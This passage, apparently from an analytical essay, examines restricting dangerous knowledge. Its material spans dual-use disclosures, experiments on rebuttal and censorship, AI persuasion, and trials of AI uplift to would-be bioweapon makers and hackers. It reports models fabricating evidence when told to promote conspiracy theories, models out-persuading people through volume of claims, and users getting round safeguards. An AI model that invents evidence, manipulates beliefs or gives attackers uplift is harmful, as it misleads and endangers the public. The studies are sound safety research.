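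Secrecy had already failed in a less visible way. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. The agency kept their work secret until 1997, but academics had published the same ideas by 1978, so the secrecy delayed public knowledge of them by only a few years.

American export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. For part of the 1990s, people could export a printed book of computer code freely but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. A district judge held that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.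 The appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption and American ones were complaining about lost sales. The rules had also led companies to build deliberately weak encryption for export. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted it, which left ordinary users, the people the rules were meant to protect, open to attack. A restriction on a defensive technology can therefore keep doing damage long after it is lifted.

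### Bird flu, botulinum and horsepox

Biologists faced the question of secrecy later than physicists and cryptographers. Hagendorff (2019) recalls in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that a 2002 paper on the synthesis of poliovirus raised fears of bioterrorism. In 2003 a group of journal editors declared that an editor might modify or decline a paper after concluding that its potential harm outweighed its benefits.

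The largest test of such secrecy came in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year.

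At the end of March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that the altered viruses were less deadly than many people had feared, and officials had heard more about how the findings might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Redaction was also hard to carry out, because nobody had a system for giving the missing details to the laboratories that needed them, and export law made it awkward to build one. In April the Dutch government granted Fouchier the export licence he needed to publish. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

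The details stayed out of print for about six months after the board's advice, though reviewers and some colleagues had already seen them. The two sides still disagree about whether withholding them achieved anything. No one has connected the papers with an attack or an accident, but the absence of known harm over a few years is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. The pause also delayed research whose value flu specialists dispute.

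Withholding the botulinum sequence in 2013, a case Lewis and colleagues describe, did clearer harm. The Californian discoverers wanted to wait for a treatment because they believed that no existing antitoxin could neutralise the new type. Other laboratories could not easily check this claim. In 2015, federal scientists who had tested the toxin reported that it was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. The secrecy had made it harder to correct the mistaken belief that led to it, much as Mill would have expected.

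A Canadian team led by David Evans recreated horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA, and told a World Health Organization committee about it in 2016. Critics objected that the work made it easier to imagine recreating smallpox itself. Evans replied that scientists already knew this was possible and that the virus might lead to a safer vaccine. Two journals rejected the paper, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after its own committee on dual-use research reviewed it. By then the experiment was over and newspapers had reported it, so the reviewers could at most have withheld the details. With many journals to choose from, authors can also keep submitting a paper until one accepts it.

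### What written instructions leave out

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If written knowledge were enough, later nuclear programmes should have been much quicker than the first. Yet Britain took almost six years from its decision to its first test, even though some of its scientists had worked at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos. Shortages of money and nuclear material also slowed later programmes, so their length is only indirect evidence that tacit knowledge matters.

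Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) makes a similar argument from interviews with people who had worked in the Soviet and American germ-weapons programmes. When Soviet managers moved production from one site to another, they could not rely on the written procedures alone and had to send experienced staff too. She also finds that secrecy hindered the weapon-makers, because officials kept teams apart and so stopped them from learning from one another.

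Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect with trained scientists among its members, is the most cited case outside governments. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released what it produced several times, with no known victims. Its chemists succeeded in making the nerve agent sarin, which the sect used in attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed members in prison and concluded in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) that a lack of practical skill was a major reason the biological weapons failed.

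The sect's history only partly supports the tacit-knowledge argument. Published science was enough for its chemists to commit mass murder, even though their product was poor and badly delivered, but its biologists needed more. The skill required can also fall over time, since commercial suppliers now do work that once took practised skill, and trials have begun to test whether AI models can coach novices through the rest. Fuchs's reports on the atomic bomb saved the Soviet Union time because its scientists already had most of the skills they needed. Restricting documents is therefore most effective against people who lack only the documents.

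### Withheld molecules and managed data

AI research has revived the question of whether journals should publish dangerous findings. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a test by researchers at a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they tested whether their software could propose poisons instead. In under six hours, the software listed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents.

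The company made none of the molecules, so the predictions remain untested, and a chemist would still have to work out how to produce them. It published a general account but withheld the list of molecules and the working details. On Hagendorff's scale for machine-learning research, which runs from a mere idea through detailed papers and trained models to a ready-made product, this disclosure falls near the lower end. The company still revealed that such predictions were possible because it wanted others in the field to take precautions.

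*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a case much like the invented DNA-screening gap. A group led from Microsoft found, in tests done only on computers, that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. The group told the software's makers and government officials in confidence, and spent months helping to prepare fixes before publishing in *Science* in October 2025. The improved software caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work, so a smaller gap remains.

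The paper is public, but its most sensitive data and methods are not. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds them and checks who is asking and why before it grants access. It sets stricter conditions for more hazardous material. Microsoft gave it money to keep the service running. The arrangement gives people with a legitimate use for the details a way to get them, which the flu board lacked in 2012. It is still too new to judge. Mill's objection about leaks applies to it, and a careful researcher without a well-known employer may find it harder to get access.

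### Committees that decide what to withhold

AI researchers have argued since at least 2019 about who should decide whether to publish high-stakes research. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley) describes mock review panels held that spring, soon after OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Participants thought that refusing to publish might delay similar work by only months or years, so they preferred to ask what defenders could do with the delay. In an admittedly unscientific survey of 20 researchers, some favoured openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should follow a common standard rather than each organisation's own rules.

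*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposed such a standard for AI safety research. Researchers would normally publish their evidence in full, but could redact it, delay it, or share it only with vetted outsiders. A committee including at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer not involved in the study, and an outside expert in the subject would have to approve each restriction. Where the knowledge is proprietary, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, except for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk.

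The committee would record who could misuse the material and on what scale, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether a milder measure would be enough. It would also state the level of restriction and a date or condition for reviewing the decision. A public log would show the kind of material withheld, the level of restriction, the review date and the members' names. Anyone could object that a restriction was too broad, that the committee was too close to the authors, or that a restriction was still in force after its review date. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would hear the challenge.

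Most of these rules respond to Navaie's own objection that a safety exception can become "a cover for selective opacity". A company could publish the tests its model passed and call the failures too dangerous to release. The log would make that pattern easier to notice, but it would not let outsiders check the reasons for withholding results. The lead researcher, who may have the most to lose from an embarrassing result, would also sit on the committee. Navaie concedes that well-funded organisations might produce convincing paperwork that means little. He would choose some claims by lottery for independent testing, which seems a stronger safeguard than the log.

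The log also creates a risk, because an entry that lists the category of withheld material and the experts who examined it would reveal more than the gaps that Flerov noticed in journals. Navaie answers that minimal details are enough to make a decision accountable. That may be true in routine cases, but in a very small field the category alone may reveal most of the secret.

Nobody has run such a committee under these rules. Navaie tried a scoring system for research practices on eight papers, but that trial did not test whether the committees would decide well. In a separate pilot, he coded ten papers alone and found that none cited an independent check of its central claim. If that holds more widely, selective openness would be hard to detect at present, with or without a formal exception for dangerous findings.

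Two other proposals rely more on outsiders who have seen the full material. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside AI companies could state whether a redaction is material to their conclusions and publish any unresolved disagreement with the company. Readers would then know whether the redacted part affects the conclusions without learning what it contains. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) would have NeurIPS, a major AI conference, appoint small confidential panels to examine material too risky to release. It points out that medical ethics boards already do this with patients' records, and computer emergency teams do it with software flaws.

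All these schemes govern people who want to publish and are willing to be reviewed. Breit could cover most of American physics by writing to a few editors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists review before publication among 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to such research. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to advance the most capable systems. He also cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed no more computing power than eight advanced chips provide, too little for inspectors to detect reliably.

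## Randomised experiments on rebuttal and on censored information

Historians can rarely say what would have happened without a particular ban or reply, but experimenters can estimate it by randomly choosing who reads a correction or gets past the censor. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in every other way. These experiments have mostly dealt with opinions and factual claims, so they are much more relevant to the poisoned-water doctrine than to the toxin recipe.

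### Fact-checks and public debates

In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks on adults in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Participants saw a false claim, a false claim followed by a fact-check, or neither, and then rated the claim on a five-point scale. The fact-checks lowered belief by at least 0.59 points on average, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Seeing a false claim alone raised belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks must mostly have corrected beliefs people already held.

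Participants read the fact-checks because the experiment showed them on screen, but in real life the people who most need fact-checks are seldom shown them. *Framing fact-checks as a "confirmation" increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* reports that earlier research found minimal evidence for the old worry that corrections "backfire", leaving people more convinced of the error.

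A better-supported worry is that corrections make people doubt true statements too. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested fact-checking and other common measures on about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced belief in falsehoods but also made people more sceptical of accurate claims. Townspeople who have heard the poisoned-water story debunked many times might therefore be slower to believe a genuine warning about their water.

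Public debate is harder than fact-checking because the audience hears the false claim from someone skilled at defending it. *Effective Strategies for Rebutting Science Denialism in Public Discussions* (Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, 2019) reports six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Participants heard or read an interview with a man who rejected the science on vaccination or, in one experiment, on climate change. Some then got a reply in which a defender of the science gave the facts, exposed a misleading technique (such as demanding that a vaccine be 100 per cent safe), or did both.

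The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Either kind of reply improved people's intention to vaccinate or to act on the climate by about a third of a standard deviation, and combining them had no clear extra benefit. American conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines seemed to gain the most, although earlier research had suggested they might react badly.

Even so, in five of the six experiments the audience's attitudes and intentions were generally worse after the debate than before it, with or without a reply. Schmid and Betsch advise scientists to take part unless their refusal would get the event cancelled. That exception supports Levy's case for declining some invitations, though on different grounds, since here the arguments themselves left listeners worse off. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions immediately after the debate, so they can't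 show whether the harm or the benefit of replying lasted.

### Replies to people who post hatred

Most rebuttal experiments test an audience, but Dominik Hangartner and colleagues tested the speakers in *Empathy-Based Counterspeech Can Reduce Racist Hate Speech in a Social Media Field Experiment* (2021). They randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive either no reply or one of three kinds of reply. One kind asked for empathy with the people under attack, another made a joke, and the third warned that friends and family might see the post.

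Over the next four weeks, users who got the empathetic reply posted less xenophobic material than the control group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and deleted more of their old posts, by about 0.2. Jokes and warnings had no consistent effect. These changes are small, but they came from a single short message sent by a stranger. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, a later experiment in the same line of research, also reports less hate speech and less sharing of it. Neither experiment measured whether users thought any better of minorities, so they may have changed what they posted without changing their minds.

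### A chatbot that argues with believers

A printed fact-check gives every reader the same answer, but people often believe the same conspiracy theory for different reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to respond to each person's reasons individually. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the reduction remained two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

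In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about errors in the study's records. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues posted corrected files in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, down from the 2,190 first reported, and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had independently reproduced the result in two experiments.

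Follow-up studies suggest that the evidence accounts for most of the effect. *Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 participants, it also persisted when people thought they were talking to a human. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to 1,224 believers in conspiracy theories about Jews in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Their experiment is about as close as any comes to the poisoned-water doctrine, which resembles a medieval libel that Jews had poisoned wells.

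A model can draw on decades of published rebuttals to old conspiracy theories but has almost none for new ones. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method just after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they studied 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of the events. Some talked to the chatbot about their beliefs, some read a sheet of 15 sourced facts, and the rest discussed cats and dogs with the chatbot. The chatbot reduced belief even though it stated when an answer was not yet known. This weakens Brandeis's assumption that rebuttal needs much time, though the believers had to complete at least five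 rounds of conversation.

In *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, told Science News that someone who is 80 per cent sure of a theory would still believe it after a 20 per cent fall, which leaves them 64 per cent sure. Most participants still believed their theory after the conversations, and Sutton doubts that the conversations addressed the psychological needs that drew them to it.

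### The same skill in the other direction

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and then talked to a model told to argue for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the ordinary version, and the third used the ordinary version with an instruction to make only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

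| Model | Belief after it promoted the theory (points out of 100) | Belief after it debunked the theory | False claims while promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

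On average, debunking a theory had no consistent advantage over promoting it, but debunking did produce more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points against the theory when the model debunked it, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it when the model promoted it. Participants rated the GPT-4o that misled them as more informative and more collaborative than the one that debunked, presumably because it agreed with suspicions they already partly held.

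Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its ability to mislead by about two-thirds and hardly affected its debunking. In about 15 per cent of these conversations, it failed to argue for the theory, often because the accurate facts it began to present contradicted it. GPT-5.2, also tested in the fourth experiment, mostly argued against theories it was instructed to promote, and belief in them fell by 14 points. The developer of a hosted model can therefore make it much more effective at promoting truth than falsehood, although three of the four newer models in the experiment did not behave that way. Someone who runs an open-weight model can omit the truthfulness instruction.

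A truthful model could still mislead somewhat by picking out suggestive facts and omitting their context. This practice, called paltering, is hard for a fact-checker to answer because each statement is correct.

Corrections worked well after the deception. In the first experiment, a second conversation rebutted the model's false claims and lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than when they started. But the correction came within minutes, and the researchers told participants that the model had misled them. People who meet a persuasive bot on social media are not told this.

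The fourth experiment also had people write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and say how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after debunking. The largest increase after promotion was 8.8 points, in conversations with Claude, and it was not quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, so a false doctrine might spread more slowly than the changes in private belief suggest. Nobody published their post, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people spread conspiracy theories.

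### Persuasion by volume

Facts often cannot settle political questions, so the danger is that the better-equipped side wins whatever its merits. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest humans were 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues themselves and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the models moved it 4.6 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the models' average.

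The models won largely by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

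In the last experiment, models and professional fundraisers asked people to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, so the model's advantage extended to real money, at least in small amounts.

Both effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The effect of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues held up better, but the follow-up stopped at two months, so it may also have faded later. A campaign could offset this by talking to people repeatedly, which costs very little with a chatbot.

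*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, tested 19 models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. It found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Mill wanted listeners to compare both sides, which is harder when one side can produce claims faster than anyone can check them. Giving both sides a chatbot would even out the number of claims, but listeners would still have more to judge than before.

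### Free access to a censored internet

Experiments on restriction are rarer because censors rarely cooperate with researchers. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested the effect of lifting a restriction. From late 2015, they randomly assigned nearly 1,500 university students in Beijing either to receive 18 months of free access to fast software for getting round China's internet controls or to go without it. They separately followed about 330 students who already had such tools. They also encouraged some students to read foreign news over four months, first with newsletters about foreign news sites and then with quizzes that paid $2.50 for answers found on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

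Access alone changed very little. Nearly half the students never used the software, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked news sites. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains this, partly because most students who used the software visited pornography sites with it, even though they knew their traffic was being logged. The main reason seems to be that the students thought foreign news was not worth their time.

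Students who received encouragement as well as access kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended, and about 23 per cent of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They learned about events that Chinese media had suppressed, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Across all these measures, access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile. The students were also more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

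The information did not spread far. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that handing out more software would not inform the whole student body, but that software plus encouragement for everyone would. On this evidence, a ban on political news can work well even if people can get around it, as long as they do not know what it hides. The evidence also shows that such a ban changes what people believe about their country, which is a serious harm if the hidden information is true.

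### Whether a ban makes material more attractive

Psychologists call the urge to recover a freedom that someone has taken away reactance. In an early test, Stephen Worchel and Susan Arnold told students that a censor had stopped them from hearing a speech (*The Effects of Censorship and Attractiveness of the Censor on Attitude Change*, 1973). The students became keener to hear it and moved towards the speaker's position, whether or not they liked the censor.

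Milder measures can have a similar effect. Brad Bushman and Angela Stack (1996), in *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit*, found that warning labels on violent television programmes increased people's interest in watching them. A platform might therefore do better to state what is false about the poisoned-water doctrine than to label it dangerous.

These experiments told everyone about the restriction, which real censors try to avoid. In April 2016, during the Beijing experiment, China blocked *The Economist*, and Chen and Yang report that students who noticed the block spent significantly more time on the magazine. Noticing was not randomised, and those students may have been its keenest readers, but the pattern fits both the study's main result and the rush to get round the Instagram block in 2014. A ban seems to attract people who notice it and already care about the material, and does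 not seem to change what everyone else does.

### People and outcomes that the experiments miss

An average change of ten points in belief is weak evidence of any effect on violence, because so few believers ever commit any. Suppose one in every 10,000 people who hear the poisoned-water doctrine would attack someone. A sample the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' would have about an even chance of containing no such person. An experimenter would need roughly 470,000 people in each group to have the customary 80 per cent chance of detecting a reply that halved the rate of attacks, and would have to let the attacks happen in order to count them. The Rwandan radio study and the research on Germany's online hate law could test for effects on violence only because they used records of whole populations.

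Committed movements are nearly as hard to study. Participants in these experiments agreed to take part, usually for pay, and most saw the argument alone on a screen, whereas a member of the poisoned-water movement would go home to friends who repeat the doctrine every day. The evidence on organised groups is mostly observational. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions over four years. Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hatred, and sarcasm could also help when organised extremists were present. But people may choose to reply in threads that were already calmer, and statistical matching cannot fully correct for that.

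The experiments are also shorter than the bans that historians study. The Beijing students had 18 months of access, and few of the other studies followed anyone for more than a few months. The Index took generations to change what Italian scholars wrote, an effect that a one-year experiment could not have detected.

All of these experiments measure beliefs or actions based on them, such as posting, donating or paying for news. None tests whether rebuttal makes people less likely to use instructions that work. The Beijing result also does not show what restricting such instructions would do. Most of those students ignored censored news because they did not think it worth having, whereas someone who searches for a way to make a toxin already wants that information.

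## Trials of how much AI help adds to a would-be attacker's ability

Someone who wants to make a toxin will look for instructions elsewhere if an AI model withholds them, so withholding them protects people only if the model gives uplift, meaning that it adds to what an attacker could do with other available sources. If *N* people attempt an attack, and each succeeds with probability *p*₁ with the model and *p*₀ without it, withholding the model prevents about *N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) attacks. When the two probabilities are equal, the restriction hinders lawful users and protects nobody. The formula leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because a model made it look easy, and a trial with recruited, paid participants can't count them either.

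### Choosing the comparison

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing the last two shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers. They define uplift as the ratio of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model gives people a new ability.

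A small trial can produce that warning by chance. If one person in fifteen could do the task unaided, a comparison group of ten would have no successes about half the time. The ratio of success rates also doesn't show how common success is, since a rise from 1 to 4 successes per 100,000 attempts and a rise from 20 to 80 per cent are both fourfold increases.

A trial can also compare two AI models, rather than a model and the internet. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of the company's new open-weight model, Beam, against a rival open model, Kimi K3. Twenty people with no scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had reconstructed years before. Ten used Beam, ten used Kimi K3, and neither group had any other source. An expert gave the Beam users an average score of 0.4 and the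 Kimi users an average of 6.6. However, nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and a single Kimi user earned about 85 per cent of that group's points.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores fit that conclusion, but the trial could not measure uplift compared with using the internet alone, because every participant had a model. It tested whether Beam adds to what an attacker could already download, which is a reasonable question for a company to ask before a release. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each release can look harmless while amateurs become steadily more capable. To avoid this sort of result, Shevlane and Dafoe advised asking what the whole field should do.

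### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial of practical laboratory work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

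The five tasks together imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. The three core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it and which supplies to use.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group reached the step. In an analysis chosen after seeing the results,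 they pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The group with AI models and the group without them both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

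### What the null result can exclude

The laboratory result leaves open the possibility that the models had an effect. For the core sequence, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which is well inside the interval. The tasks proved much harder than they expected, and only nine people in the whole trial finished the sequence. The researchers calculate that with so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a true tripling of the odds 73 per cent of the time and a true doubling only 36 per cent of the time.

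The trial did rule out some of the more alarming possibilities. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for novices like these is probably between about 2 and 13 per cent. That is far below the planned 40 per cent and below the 27 per cent that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that researchers who want to claim safety should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect above a limit set in advance. They give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect large enough to worry about. Hong and colleagues' result would pass with a fivefold limit but fail with a twofold one. The right limit depends on what the successful people could do, because doubling the number who can start a pandemic would be a disaster, while doubling the number who can make a harmless laboratory virus would hardly matter.

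### Novices at a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a seemingly opposite result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, generally did one long task each, either with or without models.

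Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, novices with models scored 41.3 per cent and those without scored 10.4 per cent. Expert biologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI, scored 31.0 per cent.

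The models alone averaged 41.1 per cent on the same pathogen questions, so most of the novices' success there could have come from passing on the models' answers. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with models did worse than a model alone, scoring 25.3 per cent compared with 49.2 per cent.

This helps explain how both trials can be right, because a person can copy a correct answer from a screen without understanding it but cannot copy a steady hand or an eye for unhealthy cells. The need for such tacit knowledge slowed several weapons programmes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The trials used many of the same models, so a difference in the technology is unlikely to explain the gap between their results. Safeguards do not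 explain it either, since Hong and colleagues' participants gained less despite having models without filters, and 89.6 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' model users gave no sign of trouble in getting past the ordinary safeguards.

Manual skill is only part of the explanation. In the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave the laboratory novices wrong sequences and suggested unsuitable supplies, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Such errors can do more harm in an experiment than on a test, because ordering the wrong materials at the start can waste the following week.

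One of the computer tasks also shows that the measured benefit of a model depends on what the comparison group has. In a long virology design problem, novices with models scored 53.4 per cent and novices without them scored 58.2 per cent, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that describes the underlying method, and finding that paper may be much of what a model would otherwise have contributed. The evidence is a little weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

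### Plans that nobody carries out

In other trials, novices plan an attack in writing, which covers more of an attacker's work than a laboratory task does. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial of an unreleased model at Amazon, with 527 non-experts and scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group wrote plans with a search engine and another with the model. A third wrote plans without the model and then revised them with it, so the researchers could separate the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

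Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then trained the model further to address the problem and updated its filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test. Experts rated between 19 and 69 per cent of the sampled material as expert-level instruction or better, depending on the type of weapon. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction and still add little that a trial can detect.

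The standard favours releasing the model because it requires two separate effects and corrects for multiple comparisons, which makes each effect harder to establish. Vaccaro and colleagues want the opposite priority because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend reporting results both with and without such corrections. The scores are also only experts' guesses about whether a plan would work.

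### Novice hackers

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because participants can attack a practice system without hurting anyone. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants tried challenges such as finding and exploiting software flaws, half with AI tools and half without. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the uplift from AI was not statistically significant and that even people with AI almost never solved the harder challenges.

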